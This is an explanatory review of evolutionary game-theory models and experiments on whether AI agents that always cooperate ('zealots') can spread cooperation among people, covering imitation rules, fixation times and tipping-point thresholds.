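# Can simple AI agents that always cooperate shift human norms? Evolutionary models, experiments and limits

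## What is an AI zealot, and how do evolutionary models represent one?

An AI zealot is an artificial agent that keeps one strategy whatever it earns and whatever others do. Researchers model zealots with evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how behaviour spreads when individuals who do well attract more imitators, or leave more offspring, than those who do badly. Recent models include artificial agents alongside people, and researchers use them partly to test whether a few agents that always cooperate can lead the people around them to cooperate too. The people in these models are the ordinary players, who may change strategy by copying others. Most of the literature concerns zealots that cooperate, but Shela and Arefin also study unconditional defectors in *Social viscosity with zealots*.

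*Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (Cardillo and Masuda, 2019) defines a zealot as a player that always cooperates and never updates its strategy, but that ordinary players may still copy. The zealot gives an undecided person one more cooperator to copy, which can be called its imitation channel. It also changes what everyone it plays with earns, which is its payoff channel. These channels can have opposing effects, because defectors can exploit an agent that sets an example of cooperation.

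### From free riders to software

The term "zealot" comes from sociology. Economists had long held that self-interested people will under-supply anything that everyone can enjoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that a person can enjoy such a good without contributing if others produce it, and that one more contribution won't produce it if they don't. In 1988 the sociologist James Coleman published "Free Riders and Zealots", which drew attention to the opposite case, groups where free riding should be common but members work hard for the shared goal. *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* (Masuda, 2012) cites Coleman for the examples of military service and team sports.

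Physicists developed a similar idea separately, using the voter model, a standard simplified model of opinion in which each person repeatedly adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, traces the idea of a stubborn participant to work by Serge Galam and Serge Moscovici in 1991, though Galam wrote of "biased" individuals. In 2003 Mobilia, in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, put one such individual into an infinite grid of voters and solved the model exactly. Neighbours could sway Mobilia's zealot, but it then returned to its favourite opinion at a set rate. It still eventually won over everybody on a line or a flat grid, but in three dimensions its influence faded with distance. This is because a voter's opinion, traced back from person to person, follows a random walk, which is certain to reach the zealot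 eventually on a line or a plane but may never reach it in three dimensions.

When zealots hold opposing opinions, however, a small number on each side keeps a population from ever reaching consensus, as Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007) found in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*. The number needed to hold opinion near an even split grows as the square root of the population, so a population a hundred times larger needs only ten times as many zealots.

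In 2012, Masuda moved the zealot from opinion models, where voters lose nothing by changing their minds, into games where cooperating earns less than defecting. Masuda did not ask where the zealots come from, and noted that evolution within the model would never produce them. That gap is awkward if the zealots are people, but software can be a zealot simply because somebody builds it that way.

Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, made the fixed player an AI agent. The published version is Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma through Discriminatory and Samaritan AIs*. Their Samaritan AI cooperates with everyone, including defectors. Their Discriminatory AI cooperates only with cooperators, so it follows a fixed rule but its actions vary. A Malicious AI always defects. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid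 populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) applied the fixed agent to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, applied it to lying and fact-checking.

Very little in the equations distinguishes these agents from a human who never changes strategy. Song and colleagues state that they represent AI capability only as commitment to a strategy, with no superior reasoning, memory or accuracy. Booker and colleagues allow for one difference, which is that people may weigh payoffs differently when deciding whether to copy a machine rather than a human.

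### Three games, and a donation

Most of the models use games in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Four payoffs define such a game: R, the reward when both cooperate; S, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector; T, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator; and P, the payoff when both defect. Cardillo and Masuda fix R at 1 and P at 0 and vary S and T, which produces three quite different social problems.

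| Your payoff when | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift (hawk-dove) | Stag hunt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both cooperate (R) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| you cooperate, the other defects (S) | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| you defect, the other cooperates (T) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| both defect (P) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does. Against a cooperator, a defector gets 1.5 instead of 1, and against another defector, 0 instead of −0.5. If everyone defects for this reason, each player gets 0 instead of the 1 they would have got if everyone had cooperated.

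The snowdrift game is named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather the other did the shovelling, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. So each player's best choice is the opposite of the partner's, and the population settles into a mixture of cooperators and defectors. With the payoffs in the table, which Masuda also uses, the mixture is half and half, because at that point both types average 0.75.

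In the stag hunt, two hunters can cooperate to bring down a stag, or either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by making the same choice as the partner. When a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator's average payoff is 1.5x − 0.5 and a defector's is 0.5x, so cooperating is better only when more than half the population cooperates. Everyone cooperating and everyone defecting are both stable, and a tipping point appears most readily in this game.

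The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. The prisoner's dilemma in the table is a donation game with b = 1.5 and c = 0.5. The game is convenient because defecting saves exactly c against any partner, so the advantage of defection does not depend on how many people cooperate. Payoffs vary between papers, so they are worth checking. Masuda's main prisoner's dilemma is milder than the donation game because it sets S equal to P, so a cooperator who meets a defector does no worse than a second defector would.

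### How ordinary players copy

After playing, an ordinary player looks at somebody else, compares payoffs and decides whether to switch. The usual formula for that decision is the Fermi rule, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took over from statistical physics:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff advantage of the person copied))

The parameter β is the selection strength. In a large population playing the donation game above, a cooperator earns 0.5 less than a defector, so the advantage is −0.5 for a defector deciding whether to copy a cooperator. The chance of copying is 1/(1 + e^0.05), or 48.8%, at β = 0.1 and 1/(1 + e^5), or 0.7%, at β = 10. For a cooperator deciding whether to copy a defector, the chances are 51.2% and 99.3%. At β = 0 the chance is always 50%.

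Under weak selection, people copy a worse-off neighbour almost as readily as a better-off one. Much of what the models predict about zealots depends on this, because an agent that always cooperates will usually earn less than the defectors who watch it.

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the payoffs. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) points out that multiplying every payoff by some factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor. This makes β hard to compare between papers. Cardillo and Masuda use β = 10 for many of their results, and Song and colleagues use formally the same value. But in a well-mixed population, Cardillo and Masuda average a player's payoff over all partners, whereas Song and colleagues add it up. Each agent in Song and colleagues' fully connected population has 899 partners, so a given payoff difference per encounter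 has the same effect as it would at a β of about 9,000 with averaged payoffs.

Masuda's work mostly uses another rule, the Moran process, in which a player's chance of being copied is proportional to its fitness. Fitness equals 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the selection strength and runs from 0 to 1. In Masuda's example, payoffs range from 0 to 2. With w = 0.1, the best-off player's fitness is then 11/9 times the worst-off player's, and the ratio exceeds 2 only when w is above one third.

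### Where a population ends up

Booker and colleagues model both well-mixed populations, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and networked populations, where people play with and copy only their neighbours. The networks are either square grids, where nearly everyone has four neighbours, or scale-free networks, where most people have few links and a handful of hubs have very many.

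An equilibrium is a mixture of behaviours in which each behaviour gains as many users through copying as it loses. It is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. An absorbing state is one the population can never leave. For example, if everybody defects and copying is the only way to change, cooperation cannot return because there is no cooperator to copy. A strategy reaches fixation when everyone uses it, and its fixation probability is the chance that a single newcomer with that strategy ends up converting everyone.

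With β = 0 and 100 players, the fixation probability is 1 in 100, since every player's strategy is equally likely to be the survivor. For the donation game with b = 1.5, c = 0.5, β = 0.1 and no AI agents, the formula that Booker and colleagues use gives a lone cooperator among 99 defectors about a 1 in 3,250 chance of taking over, and a lone defector among 99 cooperators about a 1 in 20 chance. Each decision is close to 50-50, but the small bias, repeated over thousands of decisions, makes defection much more likely to take over.

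With a zealot present, universal defection among ordinary players is no longer absorbing (a state the population can't leave), because there is always a cooperator left to copy. Nakajima and Masuda (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, note that cooperation is then certain to reach fixation in any finite population, even in the prisoner's dilemma and even with a single zealot. That certainty means little without knowing how long fixation takes. When they hold the proportion of zealots constant and let the number of ordinary players N grow, the average time to fixation increases like either N ln N or √N × e^(γN), where γ is a positive constant that depends on the payoffs, the proportion of zealots and the selection strength. Going from 100 to 1,000 ordinary players multiplies the first by 15. It multiplies the second by about 10^20 if γ is 0.05, a value picked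 only for illustration.

The same problem arises without zealots. According to the review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), in games where the two strategies can coexist, such as the snowdrift game, the time to fixation grows exponentially with population size, so in practice fixation never happens. Many results about zealots therefore describe the equilibrium of an infinite population instead, or an average over the last part of a long simulation. Song and colleagues, for instance, run their simulations for 100,000 rounds and average over the final 5,000. In each round, an agent gets on average one chance to change strategy.

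The share of zealots most naturally means zealots divided by the whole population, people and agents together. Nakajima and Masuda instead divide by the number of ordinary players, so their 0.2 means one zealot for every five ordinary players, or about 17% of the population.

### What the models count as a norm

In these models, a norm is only the frequency of a behavior. If 95 of 100 ordinary players cooperate, cooperation is the norm. The players have no views about what anyone ought to do, expect nothing of one another, and don't scold or punish defectors. Social scientists generally require more of a norm. Coleman's theory, for example, depends on communities rewarding members who punish violators.

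Suppose zealots have brought 100 ordinary players to full cooperation in the donation game above, and their operator then withdraws them. Nothing then keeps the players cooperating, and the first to defect, by mistake or out of curiosity, has the 1-in-20 chance just given of returning the whole population to defection at β = 0.1, and a 99% chance at β = 10. In the stag hunt, a cooperative majority can outlast the zealots that created it, because a lone defector among cooperators earns 0.5 while they earn almost 1. Whether the zealots have created a norm therefore seems to depend a good deal on the game.

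These models leave out what people expect of AI agents and the laws and standards that surround them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several people who build such models, lists how to represent both as open problems.

### Why model an agent that never learns?

Modellers keep the zealots' behaviour fixed partly because this makes the mathematics tractable. The state of a well-mixed population is then described by the number of cooperators among the ordinary players, and Nakajima and Masuda can derive an exact formula for the waiting time. If the agents learned too, the modeller would have to track two groups that change in response to each other. Fixing the zealots' behaviour also makes cause and effect easier to identify, because any change in behaviour has to come from the ordinary players.

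The zealot is also a reasonable description of the bots in earlier experiments that mixed people with machines. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) reports that these bots usually followed fairly simple rules. Han and colleagues defend hard-coded agents as a source of intuition, but concede that they are far less complex than current systems.

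How closely language models resemble zealots depends on which aspect of their behaviour is measured. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models of the kind a company might deploy in large numbers. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining savings with probability p. For a group that cares only about average earnings, paying is worthwhile only when p exceeds one half. But when all six players were copies of one model, four of the five models paid roughly an equal share, about 20 units, at every risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when p was zero and paying had no benefit. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came very close to being a zealot, splitting the target exactly in 99.7% of cases.

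Other changes also had large effects on the same models. Under neutral wording with no risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 18.0 units and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 19.9. When the researchers added that only the player's own final cash mattered, those contributions fell to 0.3 and 1.4. In games against scripted players who always contributed the same amount, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in what four of the models contributed, while the level of risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%. GPT-5.6 Luna normally contributed about 20 units, but it contributed 10.5 when grouped with five copies of Grok 4.20, which overcontributes, whereas a true zealot would not have cut its contribution.

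This was one game, in English, with no human players, but it suggests that the standard zealot model is weakest in leaving out systematic adjustments, such as a language model giving less whenever its partners give more. Occasional lapses are probably harmless. Masuda also simulated imperfect zealots, who at each update return to cooperation with probability 0.9 and otherwise copy others as ordinary players do, and the results hardly changed.

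## How can agents that earn less than others spread cooperation?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a zealot earns less than the defectors around it, and ordinary players prefer to copy those who earn more. Masuda showed in 2012 that zealots can still spread cooperation if players sometimes copy someone who earns less. Defectors will then sometimes copy a zealot, and zealots never switch to defecting.

### Masuda's model, step by step

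Masuda models an infinite, well-mixed population. Ordinary players have density 1 and zealots have density y, so y = 0.1 means one zealot for every ten ordinary players, or 9% of the population. A fraction x of the ordinary players cooperate. A player who meets a cooperator earns R = 1 by cooperating or T > 1 by defecting. A player who meets a defector earns nothing either way (S = P = 0).

Cooperators, zealots included, make up (x + y)/(1 + y) of the population. With selection strength w, the two kinds of player have these fitnesses:

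F_C = 1 − w + w(x + y)/(1 + y)

F_D = 1 − w + wT(x + y)/(1 + y)

At each step one randomly chosen player reconsiders. If it is an ordinary player, it picks someone from the whole population, with probability proportional to fitness, and copies them. Cooperation gains when one of the 1 − x defectors picks one of the x + y cooperators. It loses when one of the x ordinary cooperators picks one of the 1 − x defectors. Weighting each possible choice by fitness and subtracting the losses from the gains gives the rate equation, apart from a positive factor that affects only the speed:

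dx/dt ∝ (1 − x) × [(x + y)F_C − xF_D]

The zealots' example enters the equation because they count towards x + y, since others can copy them, but not towards x, since they never change strategy. Without zealots, the bracket is x(F_C − F_D), which is negative whenever anyone cooperates, so cooperation dies out.

To see when everyone ends up cooperating, suppose almost everyone already does. Then x is close to 1, F_C is 1, and F_D is 1 + w(T − 1). The bracket is positive if y is greater than w(T − 1): the zealots' extra weight as examples has to outweigh the extra fitness of a defector. Rearranged, this is Masuda's condition for full cooperation:

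T ≤ 1 + y/w

Checking x = 1 is enough because the bracket, as a function of x, starts above zero and curves downwards. If it is still positive at x = 1, it is positive for all smaller values of x too. Cooperation then spreads even if no ordinary player cooperates at the start. Masuda contrasts this with explanations based on conformity, which require a cooperative majority at the start.

With y = 0.1 and w = 0.1, full cooperation holds up to T = 2, so defection disappears even when a defector earns twice as much as a cooperator from every cooperative partner. Raising w to 1 lowers the limit to T = 1.1. Above the limit, the population settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors, and Masuda's formulas give the following results for an infinite population.

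| Selection strength w | Highest T with full cooperation, zealots 9% of everyone | Ordinary players cooperating at T = 1.5, same zealots | The same at T = 2.5 | Share of zealots needed for full cooperation at T = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 100% | 80% | 5% |
| 1/3 | 1.3 | 73% | 38% | 14% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 20% | 7% | 33% |

At w = 1, the formula for the mixture simplifies to x = y/(T − 1), which gives the 20%, or two people brought over by each zealot. At T = 2.5, each zealot brings over fewer than one person. Masuda also expected a good deal of cooperation at w = 1/3, the strength in the middle row.

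### Being copied, and changing what others earn

In the rate equation, the y in x + y represents the zealots' imitation channel, and the y inside F_C and F_D represents their payoff channel.

Suppose a zealot replaces a defector among a player's partners. If the player cooperates, they now earn R from that encounter instead of S. If they defect, they earn T instead of P. The advantage of cooperating over defecting therefore changes by (R − S) − (T − P). In Masuda's prisoner's dilemma this is 1 − T, which is negative because the zealot gives defectors one more person to exploit. The imitation channel has to overcome this added disadvantage as well as the original temptation to defect. The change is +1 in the stag hunt described earlier and −1 in the snowdrift game.

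In the donation game, Samaritan AIs do not directly narrow the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators, because defecting saves the cost of cooperating, c, against every partner, including a Samaritan. The payoff equations of Booker and colleagues, applied to N people and M Samaritans, give a gap of c + b/(N + M − 1), where b is the benefit a cooperator provides. The second term arises only because a cooperator cannot be its own partner, and it vanishes as the population grows. Samaritans raise everyone's payoff by the same amount, so under any update rule that depends only on the gap, they can spread cooperation only by being copied.

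The Fermi rule is such a rule. Setting the gap to −c in the equilibrium equation of Cardillo and Masuda gives the fraction of ordinary players who cooperate in a large population:

x = y / (e^(βc) − 1), or 1 if that is larger than 1

The outcome does not depend on the benefit b. With c = 0.5 and Samaritans making up 9% of the population, all ordinary players cooperate at selection strength β = 0.1, 15% do at β = 1, and 0.07% do at β = 10. For all of them to cooperate, the Samaritans' share of the population has to reach 1 − e^(−βc), which is 5%, 39% and 99.3% respectively. A 99.3% share means 147 Samaritans per ordinary player. The threshold that Booker and colleagues derive for infinite populations reduces to this expression. Their preprint also gives a simplified version that falls as selection gets stronger, which looks like an error.

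For finite populations, Booker and colleagues separate the effect of having Samaritans to copy from the effect of payoffs. They divide the chance that a lone cooperator takes over from defectors by the chance that a lone defector takes over from cooperators, and write the ratio as G × e^(βF). G depends only on how many Samaritans there are to copy. F adds up the payoff differences along the way, and is negative in the donation game. With 100 people, b = 1.5 and c = 0.5, a single Samaritan makes G equal to 100, which is enough to favour cooperation as long as β is below about 0.09. Ten Samaritans raise G to about 4 × 10^13, but the limit on β rises only to about 0.62, because the payoff penalty grows exponentially with β.

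Agents can also spread cooperation solely by raising cooperators' payoffs. Mobilia (2012), in *Stochastic dynamics of the prisoner's dilemma with cooperation facilitators*, modelled fixed agents that help cooperators, don't affect defectors' earnings, and are never copied. In a large population, cooperation spreads if the facilitators' share exceeds c/b, the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit, and declines otherwise. This threshold doesn't depend on selection strength, and with b = 1.5 and c = 0.5 it is a third of the population. The threshold for Samaritans depends on the cost and the selection strength, β, but not on the benefit. With the same b and c, fewer Samaritans than facilitators are needed when β is below about 0.8, and more when it is above.

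Facilitators also can't bring cooperation back once the last ordinary cooperator switches to defection, because nobody is left to copy. But in a small population, they can greatly improve cooperation's odds. In one of Mobilia's examples, the population is 200, b is 1 and c is 0.1. The formula gives a lone cooperator about a 1 in 12 billion chance of taking over without facilitators, 1 in 3,700 when facilitators are 8% of the population, and 1 in 60 when they are 12%.

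Under the Moran process the two channels are harder to tell apart, because what matters there is how large one fitness is relative to another. If Samaritans raise everybody's payoff, the cost of cooperating becomes a smaller fraction of the total. The general condition that Nakajima and Masuda derive, applied to the donation game with zealots at 9% of everyone and c = 0.5, allows rapid full cooperation for w below 0.2 when b is 1.5, and below 0.29 when b is 3. (The formula they print for this particular game has lost a factor, but it follows correctly from their general one.)

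They also notice a formal link with Mobilia's agents, which behave quite differently but lead to the same stability condition. At w = 1, full cooperation is stable if (1 + y)R is greater than T. One can read the 1 + y either as the number of cooperators available to copy per ordinary player or as a bonus that zealots give to cooperators but not to defectors.

In recent work, zealots can generally influence other agents both by playing the games that determine payoffs and by being copied. Song and colleagues' 2026 model of deception is one example.

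### Imperfect zealots, another copying rule and another game

Masuda made three changes to the model to test whether the result depended on its details. The first used the imperfect zealots described earlier and varied p, the probability that they return to cooperation at each update. At w = 0.1, even with T = 2.5, nearly everyone ended up cooperating unless p and the number of zealots were both small. At w = 1 and T = 1.5, cooperation was around 40% over a wide range of values. For each setting, Masuda started the equations from 361 different mixtures of cooperators and defectors, and all led to the same outcome. When p was large, the number of zealots mattered much more than their reliability.

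Masuda then replaced the Moran process with pairwise comparison under the Fermi rule and found qualitatively the same pattern. But this check used a selection strength (β) of only 0.5, at which a defector who earns 0.5 more than a cooperator still copies the cooperator 44% of the time. At T = 1.5, with zealots making up 9% of all players, Masuda's pairwise equation gives about 59% cooperation among ordinary players. Raising β to 10 in the same equation cuts that to about 8%. The check therefore shows that the effect doesn't depend on the Moran process, but not that it survives strong selection.

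Cardillo and Masuda later simulated 10,000 players under strong selection (β = 10), in a harsher prisoner's dilemma where a cooperator loses 0.5 when it meets a defector. Zealots had little effect on the other players. Cooperation rose noticeably when they lowered β to 1 in their equations for infinite populations.

The third change was a switch to the snowdrift game, where half the population cooperates even without zealots. The condition for full cooperation is the same as before, because S and P hardly matter once almost everyone cooperates. With T = 1.5 and w = 0.1, full cooperation requires only that zealots make up 5% of the population. At w = 1 the equations give x = 0.5 + y, so if zealots make up 9% of the population, cooperation among ordinary players rises from 50% to 60%. This result is more fragile than the one for the prisoner's dilemma, because the same zealots reduce cooperation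 among ordinary players under pairwise comparison with strong selection.

### How long full cooperation takes

A finite population with zealots is certain to reach full cooperation eventually if people change strategy only by copying, so the remaining question is how long it takes. Nakajima and Masuda model the number of ordinary players who cooperate as a random walk that changes by at most one at each step and stops only when everyone cooperates.

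They calculate the average time by adding up the expected time to get from each number of cooperators to the next. In the prisoner's dilemma, how this time grows with N depends on which side of the line T = 1 + y/w the game falls, the same line Masuda found for infinite populations. If T is below 1 + y/w, the number of steps grows like N ln N. Each step updates one player, so the number of updates per person grows only like ln N, and a population of 1,000 needs about 1.5 times as many updates per person as a population of 100. If T is above 1 + y/w, the number of steps grows exponentially with N. If T equals 1 + y/w, it grows like N^1.5.

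Below the line, the population moves on average towards cooperation at every point of the walk. Above it, the population moves on average towards the intermediate mixture, and can leave it only if people happen to keep copying the poorer player for a long time. The larger the population, the longer this has to last.

With 100 ordinary players who all defect at first, ten zealots, and T = 1.5, the exact formula gives about 40 updates per person before everyone cooperates when w is 0.1, and roughly a billion when w is 1. If people reconsidered once a day, reaching full cooperation would take six weeks in the first case and nearly three million years in the second. For most of those years, only about a fifth of the people would be cooperating.

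Nakajima and Masuda also express the split as a limit on selection strength, w. In their example with T = 1.2 and zealots making up 9% of the total population, the limit is w = 0.5. Their exact calculations agree with this, since the waiting time grows slowly with population size at w = 0.4 but very rapidly at 0.7 and 1. They prove that zealots create such a limit in every two-strategy game, so the wait is always short if selection is weak enough. Without zealots, weakening selection doesn't change how the waiting time scales with population size.

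In all of their prisoner's dilemma examples, the wait was also longer than it would have been with equal payoffs. Payoffs in this game only slow the spread of cooperation from the zealots, and it spreads only through copying that ignores payoffs.

The guarantee is fragile because a population can leave full cooperation if people sometimes defect by mistake or to experiment. The drift towards cooperation below the line is the more useful finding, since it also pushes a population back after an occasional lapse, as long as the zealots are present.

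### Must people copy players who earn less?

The argument's weak point is that it requires defectors to copy people who earn less than they do. If people copied only those who earned more, no defector in a large population playing the donation game would ever copy a Samaritan, and adding Samaritans would achieve nothing. Under the Fermi formula, the fraction of ordinary cooperators likewise falls to zero as β grows.

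In Masuda's results, zealots retain some influence at w = 1, the strongest selection the Moran process allows. Selection there is much weaker than under the Fermi rule at β = 10, so calling both "strong selection" hides most of the disagreement between the papers. With these settings and T = 1.5, a person choosing whether to copy a cooperator or a defector picks the cooperator 40% of the time under the Moran process and 0.7% of the time under the Fermi rule.

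The explanation rests on weak selection, and Masuda defends this assumption with evidence about people. In one experiment Masuda cites, participants in a prisoner's dilemma failed to imitate the most successful player about 30% of the time. People who receive help from a stranger often go on to help somebody else, though they have nothing to gain. People also take up behaviour they dislike, such as binge drinking at college, because those around them seem to approve of it. Masuda adds that experiments are evidence against extremely weak selection, but argues that w = 0.1 is not unrealistically weak.

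This defence is reasonable but incomplete. A participant who doesn't imitate the best player may have carried on as before, and a defector who keeps defecting doesn't help a zealot spread cooperation. The model works only if people switch to the less profitable behaviour after seeing someone else do it. The examples of passed-on help and unwanted drinking are closer to that, but they suggest motives, such as gratitude and a wish to fit in, that a zealot might or might not arouse.

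It is also doubtful that imitation describes what people do. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, noted that there was little or no evidence that people in repeated games imitate more successful opponents. They set out to test this by comparing players who could see others' earnings with players who could not. *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* reports that some theorists have concluded from experiments that human imitation is quite different from what the models assume, and that cooperation does not benefit as the models predict.

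The main alternative to imitation is that people learn from their own results. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) favours this approach, partly because imitation bypasses a person's own reasoning and need not lead to better outcomes. Learning this way would make it harder for Samaritans to spread cooperation in a donation game. Someone who learns only from their own earnings ignores others' examples, and will find that defecting earns c more than cooperating, whoever the partner is. Planning ahead gives them no reason to cooperate with a Samaritan either, since a Samaritan will cooperate next time regardless.

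Imitation that depends little on earnings is most plausible where people can see what others do but not what they earn by doing it. For example, people may see that a colleague is willing to help without knowing what the colleague gives up to do so. In the models, hiding payoffs would correspond to a selection strength near zero, where a small number of zealots has the largest effect.

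## When is there a tipping point, and how large must the minority be?

In the donation game, the effect of zealots is proportional to their number. In a large population with c = 0.5 and β = 1, each Samaritan AI leads about 1.5 ordinary players to cooperate, until everyone does. Stronger selection reduces the effect of each Samaritan, but the total effect remains proportional to their number. Where there is a tipping point, a few zealots have almost no effect, but a few more can lead nearly the whole population to cooperate. A deployment that stops just short of a tipping point therefore looks much like one that could never have worked.

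### How an equilibrium disappears

The stag hunt described earlier has a tipping point, and a single curve shows why. Let p be the share of the whole population that cooperates, zealots included. With the payoffs given earlier, cooperators are ahead of defectors by p − 0.5. Cardillo and Masuda give a rate equation for ordinary players who copy by the Fermi rule. In that equation, cooperation stops changing when the share of zealots, z, satisfies

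z = p × (1 − e^(β(p − 0.5)))

On a graph with p on the horizontal axis and z on the vertical axis, the curve starts at zero where nobody cooperates, rises to a peak and falls back to zero at p = 0.5. The actual share of zealots is a horizontal line on this graph. Cooperation spreads where that line is above the curve and shrinks where it is below.

A low line crosses the hill twice. If every ordinary player defects at first, cooperation grows only until the population reaches the left-hand crossing, a stable low-cooperation equilibrium with few cooperators besides the zealots. The right-hand crossing is an unstable equilibrium. Slightly to the left of it, cooperation falls back, and slightly to the right, it grows until everyone cooperates. Adding zealots raises the line, so the two crossings move towards each other, meet at the summit and vanish. Mathematicians call this merger a saddle-node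 bifurcation. The height of the summit is the tipping point, because once the line is above it, cooperation takes over wherever the population starts.

The formula gives these values for a large population at β = 10:

| Zealots as a share of everyone | Ordinary players who end up cooperating if all defect at first | Ordinary players who must cooperate at first for everyone to end up cooperating |
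| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 42% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 30% |
| 25% | 4% | 20% |
| 27% | 8% | 13% |
| 28% | 100% | 0% |

When zealots make up 27% of the population, they change the behaviour of about one in twelve ordinary players. At 28%, they change the behaviour of all of them. Smaller numbers of zealots still help by lowering the barrier, as the last column shows, so a campaign or a lucky run that brings in some cooperators is more likely to succeed.

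In the donation game, a cooperator's payoff is always c lower than a defector's, however many others cooperate. The same formula then becomes a straight line, z = p × (1 − e^(−βc)). Each value of z therefore gives only one value of p, which rises smoothly as zealots are added, so there is no tipping point. The curve for the stag hunt has a hill because cooperating becomes more worthwhile as more people do it.

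Cardillo and Masuda found no tipping point in their main prisoner's dilemma, a donation game, but got mixed results when they varied the payoffs. Some prisoner's dilemmas do produce a hill. If T is 1.05 and S is −0.95, defecting always has the higher payoff, but its advantage shrinks from 0.95 to 0.05 as cooperation spreads. At β = 10, the formula then gives a tipping point, but zealots must make up 72% of the population to reach it.

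In *Breaking co-existence*, Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) found the same division in simple games where players copy others in proportion to payoff. If players earn more by matching each other, two equilibria merge and disappear as the share of zealots rises. If they earn more by differing, the mixed equilibrium moves gradually until everyone agrees with the zealots. In the matching games, the tipping point is 10% of the population when a match pays three times as much as a mismatch, and 17% when a mismatch pays nothing.

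### The stag-hunt thresholds on one scale

In Cardillo and Masuda's stag hunt simulations with 10,000 players and β = 10, cooperation jumped from almost nonexistent to universal when zealots made up about 15% of the population. For infinite populations, they put the tipping point at about 0.4 zealots per ordinary player for β = 10 and 0.08 for β = 1, and they observed none for β = 100. These ratios are easy to misread as shares of the whole population, which is how the simulation result is expressed.

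| Stag hunt, Fermi rule | Threshold reported by Cardillo and Masuda | As a share of everyone | Summit of the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation, β = 10 | 0.15 | 15% | – |
| Equation, β = 1 | 0.08 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Equation, β = 10 | 0.4 | 29% | 27% |
| Equation, β = 100 | none observed | – | 45% |

The last column gives the exact solution of their equation and shows that a tipping point remains even under strong selection. At β = 100 the summit lies at 45%, presumably beyond the range they examined. As selection strengthens further, the threshold approaches one half, because people who respond only to payoffs won't hunt stag until at least half the population does. Weak selection lowers the threshold because people then copy some cooperators even while cooperating pays less.

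Even when everyone is counted the same way, the threshold is 15% in the simulation and 27% in the equation, at the same nominal β. Part of the reason is how players earn their payoffs. In the equation, everybody receives exactly the average payoff for their strategy, whereas in the simulation each player plays about ten games with random partners and adds up the payoffs. This makes payoff differences about ten times larger, which acts like stronger selection and would by itself push the threshold towards 45%.

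But in only ten games, some cooperators happen to meet several other cooperators, finish ahead of the defectors and attract imitators. Putting both changes into the equation gives a threshold of roughly 23%.

The starting mixture of cooperators and defectors may explain some of the remaining difference. Cardillo and Masuda start their network simulations with every ordinary player defecting, but don't give the starting mixture for their well-mixed simulations. If some ordinary players cooperated at the start, fewer zealots would be needed. In any case, changing how many games players play before they compare results can move the threshold by many percentage points, so neither 15% nor 27% is a forecast for real people.

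Their result for another copying rule needs more caution because it conflicts with their appendix. Under replicator dynamics, the infinite-population version of the Moran process, they report a critical mass of 0.3 zealots per ordinary player, or 23% of the population, in all three games and at any selection strength. But at w = 0.49, the appendix lists 0.06 for the stag hunt, 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma and no value for the snowdrift game.

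For the prisoner's dilemma, their equation gives Masuda's condition, so full cooperation requires at least w(T − 1) zealots per ordinary player, where w is the selection strength. With T = 1.5, this minimum is 0.05 at w = 0.1 and 0.245 at w = 0.49. Cooperation rises smoothly as the number of zealots approaches the minimum, with no sudden jump. At w = 0.49, 19% of ordinary players cooperate when there are 0.1 zealots per ordinary player, and 63% do when there are 0.2. In the stag hunt, cooperation does jump under this rule, at the 0.06 zealots per ordinary player given in the appendix, which is about 5% of the population.

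### Conventions can tip with fewer people

The best-known figures for committed minorities, 10% and 25%, come from research on conventions, such as which name to use for something. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) uses a version of the naming game, a model in which people settle on a word by talking in pairs. Each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. A random speaker voices one of their opinions. If the listener already holds it, both drop the other opinion, and if not, the listener adds it. Everyone starts with B except a committed minority that always says A.

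The tipping point is a minority of 9.79% of the population. When the minority is just below this size, about 65% of the population still hold only B, and when it is just above, everybody ends up with A. In a finite population everybody eventually ends up with A in either case, but the time this takes grows exponentially with population size below the tipping point and only logarithmically above it.

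The threshold is low partly because people in this model change their minds easily. Somebody who holds B drops it after hearing A just twice in a row, and nobody weighs what they might lose by switching. Xie and colleagues say the model suits situations where people lose little by changing their opinion, or where they change it without deliberating.

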